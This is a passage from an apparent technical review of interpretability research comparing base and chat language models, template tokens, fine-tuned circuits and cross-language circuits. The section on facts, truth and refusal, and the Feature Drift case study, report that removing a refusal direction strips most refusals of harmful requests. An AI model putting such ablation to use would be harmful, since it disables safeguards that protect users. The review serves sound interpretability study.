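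| Activations given to the chat model's later layers | Divergence, full response | Divergence, first nine tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base activations everywhere | 0.282 | 1.047 |
| Chat activations at template tokens, base elsewhere | 0.239 | 0.507 |
| Base activations plus the more chat-specific half of 3,176 features | 0.230 | about 0.52 |
| Base activations plus everything the crosscoder captured | about 0.12 | about 0.23 |

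Restoring the template tokens removed 52% of the divergence over the first nine tokens of the response, about as much as adding 1,588 crosscoder features at every token. Over the full response, it removed only 15%. Minder and colleagues conclude that much of the chat behaviour is concentrated in the template tokens, but their results support this much better for the opening of a response than for the rest.

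The "first nine tokens" are the second to tenth tokens of the response. Minder and colleagues left out the first because the model predicts it at the last template token, where the chat activations would make the divergence almost zero. The model predicts each of the next nine at a position with base activations, so restoring the chat activations at the template tokens can reduce the divergence only if later layers attend to those tokens. The result is therefore good evidence that the chat model uses information stored at the template tokens.

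It is less clear what information the model uses from the template tokens. They could carry a summary of the message, or only a signal that a conversation is under way and a reply is due. The base model may also produce unhelpful activations at these tokens because it never learned to use them, in which case replacing the activations would help whatever the message was. One could test this by inserting chat activations recorded at the template tokens of an unrelated message. If they removed as much divergence as activations from the original message, the benefit would come from the format. Inserting chat activations at an equal number of message tokens would show whether template positions are special, but Minder and colleagues' baselines don't include this.

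*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that some safety behaviour in chat models also depends on information at template positions.

### Swapping template tokens in an image generator

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a swap of this kind in Qwen-Image, an image generator. A language model encodes the user's request inside a chat template, and the generator receives the encoded request and the five template tokens that follow it.

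Li and colleagues combined the request tokens from one prompt with the template tokens from another, and the image still followed the request. When they replaced the template tokens with their average over 100 prompts, the new images had a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals, although a few changed considerably. So the template tokens gave the generator little information that wasn't already in the request.

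This is compatible with the Gemma result. Li and colleagues took activations from the language model's last layer, where most template positions only have to predict the next template token, while Minder and colleagues studied a middle layer. The generator also had access to the whole request, so it could have worked without a summary even if one existed.

The same five tokens mattered much more inside the generator. With short prompts, they received 76% of the attention from image tokens to text, and further interventions showed that they helped preserve the identity of the object in the picture. They picked up this identity from the partly formed image rather than from the request. With prompts averaging 82 tokens, their share of the attention fell to 29%, but each template token still received about seven times as much as the average request token.

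A left-to-right language model has no such route, because its template tokens can't attend to the reply that follows them. But the experiment shows that a token can start with almost no information about the request and gain it in later layers. Testing template tokens at a single layer could therefore miss what they do.

### Comparing circuits with and without a template

Adding a template also moves the message tokens to later positions. In the table at the start, "cold" moves from position 4 to position 7, so a comparison has to match message tokens by word instead of by position number. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) shows that results can be hard to interpret without this matching. It condensed an instruction to name a country's capital into one vector, built from the activations at tokens 4 and 5 and the last token. The vector gave 85.1% accuracy in the base version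 of Llama-3.1-8B, but a vector built by hand in the same way gave about 5.9% in the chat-formatted Instruct version.

This drop can't be attributed to the template alone, because the model's weights also changed and the same position numbers refer to different tokens once a template is present. Running both versions of the model with and without the template would separate the template's effect from that of the weight change.

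A chat template also changes the last token. In the indirect object task, the name mover heads act at the final "to", but a templated prompt ends several tokens later. Merging edges across positions, as Feldhus and colleagues do, would hide this change in position. To keep "to" as the last token, a researcher could put the unfinished sentence at the start of the assistant's turn. The model would then continue its own turn instead of answering a user, which may also affect the circuit.

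The eight added tokens also take up attention, which matters for methods with an attention threshold. ACC++, for example, uses a threshold of 2.5 times an even share. At the end of the plain question, with five tokens to attend to, the threshold is 2.5/5 = 0.50. At the end of the templated question, with 13 tokens, it is 2.5/13 = 0.19. A head that gives "cold" 30% of its attention in both prompts would therefore be in the circuit only for the templated question.

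Patching can also miss template tokens that the model needs. If the clean and corrupted prompts use the same template, every activation before the message is identical in both, because those tokens can't attend to later ones. Patching these activations changes nothing, so their edges score exactly zero, even if the model would fail without them. Template tokens after the message can appear in the circuit, but only for the information they carry about the difference between the two messages.

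A control with meaningless tokens helps separate the template's effects from those of a longer prompt. For the example question, three filler tokens would go before the message and five after it, with everything else unchanged. Suppose two circuits found on separate halves of the plain prompts share 79% of their edges, the plain and filler circuits share 62%, and the plain and templated circuits share 57%. The template then lowers the overlap by 22 percentage points, 17 of which would have occurred with any eight extra tokens.

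The model must still be able to answer correctly when filler replaces the template. Ending both the filler and the template with the same line break keeps the last token constant. Several fillers are better than one, since even a meaningless token can have associations for the model. For their Llama crosscoders, Minder and colleagues replaced some template markers with ordinary tokens, including four hash signs, which introduce a heading in many documents.

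## Whether findings from a base model hold in its chat version

Many circuit studies use base models, but most people use chat models, which have different weights and receive prompts in a template. If a circuit found in the base model fails in the chat version, either change could be responsible.

### Separating the weights from the format

A two-by-two design separates these changes by running both sets of weights on both plain and templated prompts. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, filled three of the four cells for eight pairs of base and chat models. The table shows how often they gave a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" when asked about themselves:

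| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 12% | Not tested |
| Chat weights | 36% | 53% |

Comparing rows within a column isolates the effect of the weights, and comparing columns within a row isolates the effect of the template. Here the chat weights added 24 percentage points in plain text, and the template added another 17. The most common comparison, between a base model on plain text and a chat model with its template, changes both at once and so can't separate their effects.

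The diagonal comparison can also hide opposing effects. Claims of inner experience, with phrases like "I feel", appeared in 5.5% of replies from base models, 15% from chat weights in plain text, and 1% from chat weights with the template. Comparing only the first and last figures would show a decrease of 4.5 percentage points and miss the two larger changes.

Giving the base model chat-formatted prompts would show whether the template affects base and chat weights differently, but the results are often hard to interpret. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the input vectors for the Laguna models' chat markers start at random values and stay there throughout pretraining, so a base model from that stage has never learned what the markers mean. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish. One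 workaround is to write the roles in ordinary text, as *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) does for Llama-3.1-8B with "User:" and "Assistant:". This avoids the unfamiliar tokens, but it isn't the template that the chat model uses.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) shows how much the prompt format can distort a comparison between base and chat models. It stud ied caving, where a model gives up a correct answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B." A model can only cave on questions it would otherwise get right, and four of the six base models got few questions right with a prompt template. When both versions were given the template, chat training seemed to increase caving in four of the six pairs. In plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

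The attention heads that cause caving to a hint were already present in the base models. Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, made it cave in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads that Gupta and colleagues had identified in Meta's chat version reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers, compared with at most 3% for random heads. The lightly tuned models also got fewer questions right without a hint, so some of what counts as caving may be ordinary error. Still, a base model that fails with a chat template may have the mechanism and lack only training on the format.

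### Circuits after fine-tuning

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested whether a base model's circuit still works after fine-tuning. Their task was entity tracking, the same kind of box question that Rai and colleagues used, with seven boxes. They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, an early Meta base model, and ran the same heads in three fine-tuned versions with all other heads ablated:

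| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Vicuna is the only chat model among the three fine-tuned models, and Llama's entity-tracking circuit transferred to it almost perfectly. But Vicuna was hardly better than Llama at entity tracking, so this result doesn't show what happens to a circuit when chat training changes the behaviour.

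The two arithmetic models did improve. Separate searches found a circuit of 175 heads in each, which roughly contained the original 72. Prakash and colleagues then copied the output of the heads that retrieve the object's name from each arithmetic model into Llama-7B. This raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, so its later layers could use the improved output without further training. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism and added heads with the same functions.

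*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) studies a behaviour that chat training changes. Each prompt gives a false statement, then repeats it without the last word: "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The model can complete the sentence with the false answer from the prompt or with what it learned in training. The base and chat models received identical tokens, with no chat template, so only their weights differed.

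| Model | Base model followed the prompt | Chat model followed the prompt | Head overlap | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Pandere and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly keeps the same heads but changes how strongly the models use them. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt made every model follow it less often, both before and after chat training. It is less clear whether the edges also stay the same, because without a split-half ceiling, Qwen's overlap of 0.39 could reflect either new connections or noise in the search.

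The effect of the new weights also depended on wording. When the false claim came in a longer passage with supporting details, all the models followed it at least 88% of the time, and the difference between base and chat versions nearly disappeared.

Pandere and colleagues expect steering tools built on base models to work on deployed chat models. Their circuits support this for plain text, but deployed chat models normally receive a template. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) comes closer to deployment by comparing the Llama-3.1-8B base model on plain text with the chat version on templated text, using the same phrasing. Despite both changes, the two versions shared seven of the ten strongest heads in a group from earlier layers and nine of the ten strongest in a group from later layers. The strongest early heads had more than twice the effect in the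 chat model that they had in the base model. Because the weights and the template both changed, either could have strengthened these heads.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, where a number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. The circuits for anchoring in base and chat models shared 64% to 66% of their top edges. For comparison, the circuits for low and high anchors within the same model shared 66% to 71%, so switching from the base model to the chat model changed the top edges only slightly more than changing the anchor did.

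### Facts, truth and refusal

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, examined where models process facts. They paired a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", with a false one that differed only in the city. They copied the residual stream from the true statement into the false one, one layer and position at a time, and measured how far the model's output shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Every prompt began with four worked examples, and none used a chat template.

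The resulting maps were nearly identical in the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. Du and colleagues conclude that chat training doesn't move stored facts. But the correlations probably overstate the similarity, because Du and colleagues first set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which removes differences among weaker locations. The method also makes some agreement likely, because copying the city's activations in an early layer largely replaces one city with another, and any competent model should respond to that.

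Patching activations from one model into another is a stricter test. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the versions with further training, but the reverse often failed. The later layers of a chat model can therefore still use the base model's representation of a fact, but chat training also creates representations that the base model can't use.

Whether a direction transferred from a base model to its chat version depended on what it represented. Du and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. A probe built from the base model's direction classified statements in the chat model about as well as the chat model's own probe, and the two differed by less than four points on six datasets. The base model's direction also worked for steering the chat model.

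The base model's refusal direction, computed in the same way from harmful and harmless requests, did not transfer to the chat model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally refused 98% of the harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. Adding the base model's direction made the chat model refuse 8% of harmless requests, while adding its own direction made it refuse 100%. The base model's direction worked better in a version with only supervised fine-tuning, where adding it produced refusals 85% of the time. Du and colleagues picked the layer and token position that worked best for refusal, so the directions may differ partly because they were taken at different places.

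### Features that respond to new triggers

If base and chat models use similar features, a sparse autoencoder trained on one should reconstruct the activations of the other. In 2024, researchers found that this usually works. In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, they replaced the chat model's activations in a middle layer with reconstructions from the base model's autoencoder. The chat model then predicted text almost as well as it did with reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on its own activations.

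There were two exceptions. First, the autoencoders failed on activations with unusually large norms, which the researchers had to leave out of the main results. These activations made up less than 1% of the total and came mostly from beginning-of-text markers and line breaks. This matters for comparisons that use templates, because some contain many line breaks. Second, the base autoencoder for Gemma v1 2B reconstructed chat activations poorly, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also notes. Chat training had changed that model's weights by an unusually large amount.

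Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of new text from the effect of new weights. They trained autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families and applied them in three settings:

1. The base model reading web text
2. The base model reading conversations
3. The chat model reading conversations

The change of text between the first and second settings increased the variance that the autoencoder failed to explain by about 5%, and the switch to the chat model in the third added only 2% to 3%. More than half of the increase therefore came from the text, but comparing only the first and third settings would have made all of it look like an effect of chat training. In the Qwen2.5 models, neither change made much difference, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in the base models' training data.

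They propose that chat training mostly causes feature drift, in which existing features start responding to different inputs. To test this, they ran both versions of each model on the same web text and selected the 13% to 17% of tokens where the activations differed most. The base autoencoder still reconstructed the chat activations fairly well, but the two versions shared only about 18 to 67 of the 100 features active at each token (a Jaccard overlap of 0.1 to 0.5).

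That overlap is hard to interpret without a noise ceiling, because features near the top-100 cutoff can easily drop out. Choosing the tokens that differed most also makes low overlap more likely.

A case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B provides causal evidence. Galichin and colleagues identified the 64 features that most strongly distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, then did the same for the base model. Only five features were in both sets. They combined each set into an approximation of the chat model's refusal direction. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's features reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base model's features reduced it to only about 70%.

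The features came from an autoencoder trained on the base model, so the chat model's refusals depend at least partly on directions the base model already had. But the better approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, which leaves about three quarters of that direction's squared length unexplained. Some of the unexplained part could be new in the chat model, and an autoencoder trained only on the base model isn't designed to find new features, such as the chat-only ones that the crosscoder found in the same model.

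This case study also gave the two models different prompt formats. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the last template token and the base model's at a line break after a plain request, so part of the change in features could come from the template. Running the chat model on the plain requests as well would show how much of the change comes from the template.

### Late layers and the states that feed them

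If a chat model's late layers produce a behaviour that the base model lacks, chat training may have changed those layers so that they produce it from almost any input, or they may depend on changes in earlier layers. Zhou (2026) tested these possibilities in *Same Targets, Different Computation* by combining the early layers of one version with the late layers of the other.

The method first lets both versions continue the same plain prompt until they prefer different next tokens. At that point, Y is the logit of the chat model's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice. Zhou measured Y for all four combinations of early and late layers, then calculated how much the chat model's late layers raise it:

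Δ_base = Y(base early, chat late) − Y(base early, base late)

Δ_chat = Y(chat early, chat late) − Y(chat early, base late)

The difference, C = Δ_chat − Δ_base, measures how much the late layers depend on the chat model's earlier computation. If C is near zero, the late layers work about equally well with either version's early layers.

Across five pairs of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, swapping in the chat model's late layers had an average effect of 0.76 logits with the base model's early layers (Δ_base) and 2.44 logits with the chat model's own (Δ_chat), so the difference, C, was 1.68. The late layers had changed, but less than a third of their effect remained when they followed the base model's early layers. The swap made the chat model's preferred token the top choice in 51% of cases with the chat model's early layers, but in only 22% with the base model's.

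These numbers describe only tokens on which the two versions disagree. C was also unusually large at the first disagreement; at random later disagreements, it was 56% as large. C stayed positive in all five pairs at every point where Zhou divided the layers, from 40% of the way through the model to the final block.

Other kinds of training gave different results. The late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, raised Y on maths prompts by 3.43 logits when combined with the base model's early layers and by 3.28 with its own. A large change in late layers can therefore work almost independently of changes in earlier ones. On a broader set of 1,400 prompts, C ranged from −0.54 to 2.20 across seven models trained from the same Llama base.

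Released models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to explain this range, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Zhou fine-tuned two versions of each base model to give identical responses in one of four formats, such as JSON or a reversed answer. One version received ordinary instructions for the format, while the other received invented codes such as "DAX". Using codes increased C in all six training runs, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. The codes therefore increased the dependence on earlier layers, although C was still negative in two of the three Llama runs.

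Zhou suggests that the early layers must first interpret a new code, whereas a base model can already interpret an ordinary instruction. The special tokens in a chat template are also codes that a model has to learn, so they might have a similar effect. Zhou compared the released models on plain prompts, so the comparison did not test this.

A late-layer mechanism found in a chat model may look self-contained but depend on the chat model's earlier states. The crossed design can test for this by running the mechanism on the base model's states instead. Du and colleagues' patching results suggest that this dependence will vary by behaviour, since the base model's representations of facts mostly still work when patched into chat models.

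### Opening words that bring out reasoning

Given the same prompt, base and chat models may start their replies differently, and every later token depends on that opening. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found that two opening tokens can account for much of the apparent difference in reasoning ability between a base model and a version trained with reinforcement learning.

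One study searched for reply openings that the base model was already fairly likely to produce, then picked the one that gave the most consistent answers across repeated attempts, which requires no answer key. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". Starting every reply this way raised the base model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, also about the level of its RL-trained version.

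RL raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 14% to 65% in Olmo and that of "Alright," from 4% to 58% in Qwen. Given the same preceding text, the base and RL-trained models differed most in their predictions for the first two tokens and made similar predictions after that. When the Olmo base model continued an opening written by the RL-trained model, it was about as accurate as the RL-trained model. Longer replies don't explain the improvement, because the "Okay" opening also helped when Wang and colleagues cut all replies to the same length.

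The cue's effect seems to come from associations in the training data. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one stage of Olmo's training. When Wang and colleagues repeated part of that stage with "okay" replaced by "chicken", starting replies with "Chicken" gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited data. In a similar experiment, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", and the instruction "Think duck duck goose" became about as effective as "Think step by step". Phrases with unrelated meanings can therefore produce similar behaviour, so a reworded instruction may fail because the model lacks the right association rather than the ability to do the task.

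These results don't cover ordinary chat training, because the RL-trained models were trained directly from base models, without the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes first. The search also found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and Olmo's training data paired similar openings with reasoning unusually often.

Another possible control for the two-by-two design is to repeat the comparison with both models given the same opening to their reply. If a chat model starts with "Okay" and a base model starts with "Answer", comparing their circuits halfway through the reply mixes the effect of the weights with the effect of the preceding text. A difference that disappears when the openings match probably came from how the models began, while one that remains is better evidence that chat training changed the later computation.

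## Circuits shared between languages

Translating a prompt replaces nearly every token but can leave the task the same. If a model uses the same attention heads for an English sentence and its Spanish translation, a circuit found in English may also explain the model's behaviour in Spanish, and an intervention tested only in English may work there too.

### Matching a task across languages

Researchers usually write one template, translate it, and fill each version with minimal pairs, prompts that differ only in the feature under study. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) uses the template "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun] [verb form]". One Spanish pair ends in "Yo como" ("I eat") and "Tú comes" ("you eat"), and the model has to predict the last token of the verb.

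Using the same template for every language can make the languages look more alike than they are in ordinary text. Every prompt puts the pronoun just before the verb, although Spanish speakers usually leave it out. Some attention heads may matter in many languages only because the template always puts the subject in the same place.

Patching also requires the two prompts to line up token by token, so Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs whose two forms differ only in the last token. Their filter keeps "meter" (to put), which splits into "met" + "o" and "met" + "es", and drops "conocer" (to know), which splits into "con" + "oz" + "co" and "con" + "oces". The remaining verbs tend to have a stable stem, so the filter can remove verbs that change more than their ending.

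A second filter removes prompts that the model gets wrong, so that a failure in one language isn't mistaken for a different mechanism. But the model may fail on some prompts because the shared heads don't handle them, in which case the filter leaves only the cases that favour sharing. Five of the 34 languages that Gidi and colleagues started with fell short of the required 50 prompts in every model: Irish, Welsh, Persian, Slovenian and Ukrainian. Irish and Welsh are the only two of the 34 in which the verb normally comes before its subject, so the study lost two of its most informative test cases.

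### Two early comparisons

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) compared subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish in Gemma 2B, using only words that the tokeniser keeps whole. In both languages, head 13.7 carried the subject's grammatical number to the last position before the verb. A neuron in the same layer's MLP block responded to this signal by raising the scores of verb forms that matched the subject's number.

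To test whether the model uses the same signal in English and Spanish, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the direction along which the head's output varied most on English sentences. Adding this direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences made the model prefer plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it made the model prefer singular verbs after plural subjects. Most of the other top predictions stayed the same. In Gemma 2 2B, a direction from head 19.3 reversed the preference for plural subjects but only weakened it for singular ones.

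The circuits differed more after this point. The MLP block in layer 17 contributed notably more in Spanish than in English, and one of its neurons promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. The model seems to represent the subject's number the same way in both languages but to use partly different neurons to produce a matching verb.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, compared two less closely related languages, English and Chinese. They ran BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts in both languages and recorded how often each head made a sizeable contribution to the residual stream. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese, but at only 0.48 between English IOI and an English past-tense task. The heads also had largely the same roles in both languages, such as detecting the repeated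 name or copying the other one.

Training on both languages isn't necessary for this similarity. Zhang and colleagues found much the same sequence of steps in GPT-2 small and in a Chinese model with the same architecture. They matched heads by function rather than by number. One difference is that GPT-2 small has negative name movers, while the Chinese model has a head that reads directly from the duplicate token heads and lowers the score of the repeated name.

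Their past-tense task requires a step in English that Chinese doesn't need. Given an English prompt such as "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", the model has to produce "walked". Chinese verbs don't change for tense, so in Chinese the model only has to repeat the verb. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, three heads in layer 21 that copy the verb mattered in both languages. When Zhang and colleagues patched the English prompts, two heads in layer 19 that favour past-tense forms had the largest effect. They plotted the activity of one of these two heads, which was rarely active in Chinese.

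Ablating the MLP blocks in the last few layers reduced the model's accuracy at choosing the past over the present form in English from 97% to 47%. Chinese has no such choice, so a fairer comparison uses how often the right word was the model's top prediction, which fell from 58% to 18% in English and from 25% to 24% in Chinese. Chinese accuracy started lower and had less room to drop, but a change of one point suggests that these blocks contributed little to repeating a verb.

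### Head maps in 29 languages

These studies each compared two languages, which isn't enough to show what makes circuits similar. Gidi and colleagues compared 29, using six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In 24 of the languages, the verb changes with the subject in the tested contrasts. In Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish it doesn't, and in English it changes only in the third person singular ("I speak", "she speaks").

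For each contrast, such as "I" against "you", they ran the model on the corrupted prompt and replaced one attention head's output with its output on the clean prompt. They scored the effect in two ways. Target-logit recovery is the average increase in the logit L of the clean prompt's correct token y:

M_target = mean of [L_patched(y) − L_corrupted(y)]

Minimal-pair recovery uses the difference between the logits of the two competing endings:

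Δ = L(clean ending) − L(corrupted ending)

M_pair = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Here each Δ is an average over prompts, and the full formula adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. A made-up example shows how the measures can disagree. The clean prompt calls for "como" and the corrupted one for "comes":

| Run | Logit of "como" | Logit of "comes" | Target-logit recovery | Minimal-pair recovery |
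|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 10 | – | – |
| Corrupted | 10 | 14 | – | – |
| Corrupted, head A patched | 12 | 13 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Corrupted, head B patched | 12 | 16 | 2 | 0 |

Head B makes both forms of the verb more likely, so it doesn't help the model choose between them. Minimal-pair recovery is the only measure that distinguishes it from head A. But this measure needs two different verb endings, so it can't be used for Swedish, where "talar" (speak) is the same for every person.

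Gidi and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between the head maps of each pair of languages, using absolute scores from the same model and contrast. With minimal-pair recovery, the average correlations among languages that mark agreement were:

| Contrast | First form to second | Second form to first |
|---|---|---|
| I / you (singular) | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| I / he | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| we / they | 0.52 | 0.50 |
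| he / they | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The correlations averaged 0.59 overall, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so some pairs of languages had very similar maps and others had little in common. Correlations were lower and more variable with target-logit recovery, which suggests that languages share more of the mechanisms for choosing an ending than of the other mechanisms that make a verb form likely.

Target-logit recovery also allows comparisons with languages that don't mark agreement. In every model family, maps were more similar between two languages that mark agreement than between one that does and one that doesn't. The maps of the four languages without agreement weren't especially similar to one another.

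English provides the most direct test, because the language stays the same while the need for agreement changes. In all six models, the head maps for English were closer to those of the agreeing languages when the contrast involved the third person singular than when both verb forms were the same, as in "I speak" and "you speak". The increase in similarity was largest in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1, and small in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B.

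Noise could produce part of this pattern. When both prompts call for the same verb form, changing the pronoun probably has little effect on that form's logit. The patching scores would then be small, so noise would make up more of each map and lower the correlation. This could also explain why the closely related languages Danish, Norwegian and Swedish don't stand out as a group. A split-half ceiling for each language and contrast would help show how much of the pattern comes from noise.

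A ceiling would also make the average correlation of 0.59 easier to interpret. If maps from two independent sets of Spanish prompts correlated at only 0.70, and other languages were equally noisy, 0.59 would imply a true correlation of about 0.84.

The method used to compare the maps can also exaggerate sharing. Because it takes absolute values, a head that promotes the right ending in one language and suppresses it in another counts as a match. The Pearson correlation also depends heavily on the largest scores. In a model with 1,024 heads, the correlation would be 1 if the same head had the only nonzero score in both languages, and about zero if that head differed between them. A high correlation may therefore reflect a few strong heads in common rather than a whole circuit.

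Gidi and colleagues also examined where the 20 highest-scoring heads attend when the model predicts the ending. In languages that mark agreement, these heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in languages that don't. This fits the idea that the model has to look up the subject only when the verb's form depends on it.

Heads in the top 20 of both languages have an average similarity of 0.93 between languages when their attention is summarised as three shares (pronoun, infinitive and everything else). This is weaker evidence, because most attention goes to "everything else" in every group. The average profiles for languages with and without agreement have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though the analysis is supposed to tell these groups apart.

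In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, instruction tuning didn't consistently raise or lower the similarity between languages. In BLOOM-1.7B, similarity generally rose during pretraining, so the model didn't start with a common agreement circuit. All these results cover only attention heads, not the MLP blocks, where the two earlier studies found the clearest differences between languages.

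### Indirect object identification in four languages

An attention head can be part of the circuits for two languages and still respond to different content in each. Franco and colleagues tested for this with ACC++, which traces the signals that make a head attend to particular tokens. They wrote 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using four sentence frames and both name orders, and tested them on Gemma-2 2B and mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 61 languages.

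Most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, but the signals differed more than the components did. In mGPT, the circuits grouped first by which name the template put first, then by language. The circuit for a Spanish prompt that names the subject first therefore tends to be closer to the circuit for an English prompt with the same name order than to the circuit for a Spanish prompt with the opposite order. Spanish and Portuguese prompts mixed more than the others. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits grouped by language rather than name order, so which of the two makes the larger difference depends on the model.

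Some signals that look specific to a language may come from small differences between the translations. The Spanish prompts contain "le dio" or "le entregó", where "le" already refers to the person receiving the object, while the English prompts have no such word. Text in different languages also splits into different numbers of tokens, which changes the attention threshold for including a head in the circuit.

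Franco and colleagues then compared the circuits with URIEL+, a database of language features. For each pair of languages, they matched prompts by frame and name order and averaged the Jaccard distance between their circuits. The table shows how this average correlated with two measures of linguistic distance:

| Model | Syntactic distance | Genetic distance (shared ancestry) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.83 | 0.88 |
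| Gemma-2 2B | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Each of these correlations is based on only six language pairs, which aren't independent because each language appears in three of them. A permutation test can account for this by relabelling the four languages, but only 24 relabellings are possible, so the p-value can't be below 1/24, or about 0.04, even for a perfect match.

English is also the only one of the four that isn't a Romance language. The correlations may mostly show that circuits for English differ from those for the other three, and any property that sets English apart, such as its vocabulary or how it is tokenised, could correlate just as well. If one language's circuits stood out for no linguistic reason, there would be a one in four chance that the language was English. The result in Gemma does little to resolve this problem, because it comes from the same languages and prompts. Four other kinds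 of linguistic distance, including geographic and phonological distance, did not correlate significantly with circuit distance in Gemma. Franco and colleagues call the analysis suggestive rather than conclusive.

Franco and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B an English sentence in which Mary gives someone a book and a card, followed by its French translation without the last word: "Marie m'a donné un livre et une". The model gave "carte" a probability of 99%, compared with 8% without the English sentence. Much of the circuit for this bilingual prompt matched the one for "Mary gave me a book and a", but two additional heads, 18.6 and 19.1, attended from "une" to the English word "card".

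### Language or operation

The best predictor of whether two prompts share a circuit seems to be the operation they require, such as finding the name that doesn't repeat or making a verb agree with its subject. The similarity of the languages also affects how much of the circuit they share. The clearest direct comparison is in BLOOM, where the same task in two languages gave a higher correlation than two tasks in the same language. But this comparison covers only one pair of tasks, and the two IOI datasets also had the same sentence structure.

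Causal evidence from more languages supports the same conclusion. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) studied number agreement, the choice between "he" and "she", and questions with a missing object in four models and 15 languages. The researchers learned a single direction in the residual stream for each construction and language. For instance, replacing a singular sentence's value along the number direction with the value from its plural counterpart should change "is" to "are". They then applied the direction learned in each language to sentences in the others.

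Directions worked significantly better on the same construction in another language than on a different construction, including when the languages used different scripts. But transfer weakened as the syntactic distance between languages grew, at all nine combinations of construction and sentence position that Boguraev and colleagues analysed. Belonging to the same language family predicted transfer less consistently. Languages with similar syntax also tend to share more tokens and related words, so the results can't establish which kind of similarity matters.

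A model may use different individual units to perform the same operation in different languages. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for the 1% of residual-stream dimensions that best distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. In Gemma-3-4B, the sets for agreement in English and Russian overlapped by 10%, and those for English and Chinese by 2.2%, compared with 1% expected by chance. The sets found from two halves of the data for a single English phenomenon overlapped by 83% on average.

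The Chinese figure is weak evidence about the effect of language alone, because the Chinese tests involve different kinds of agreement, such as matching a noun with the right measure word. A fairer comparison covers subject-verb number agreement in 90 languages, where the overlap ranged from 72% for Czech and Serbo-Croatian to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Among the 57 languages with complete data, the overlap rose with syntactic similarity. Even for the same operation, then, the overlap at this level of detail depends heavily on which languages are compared.

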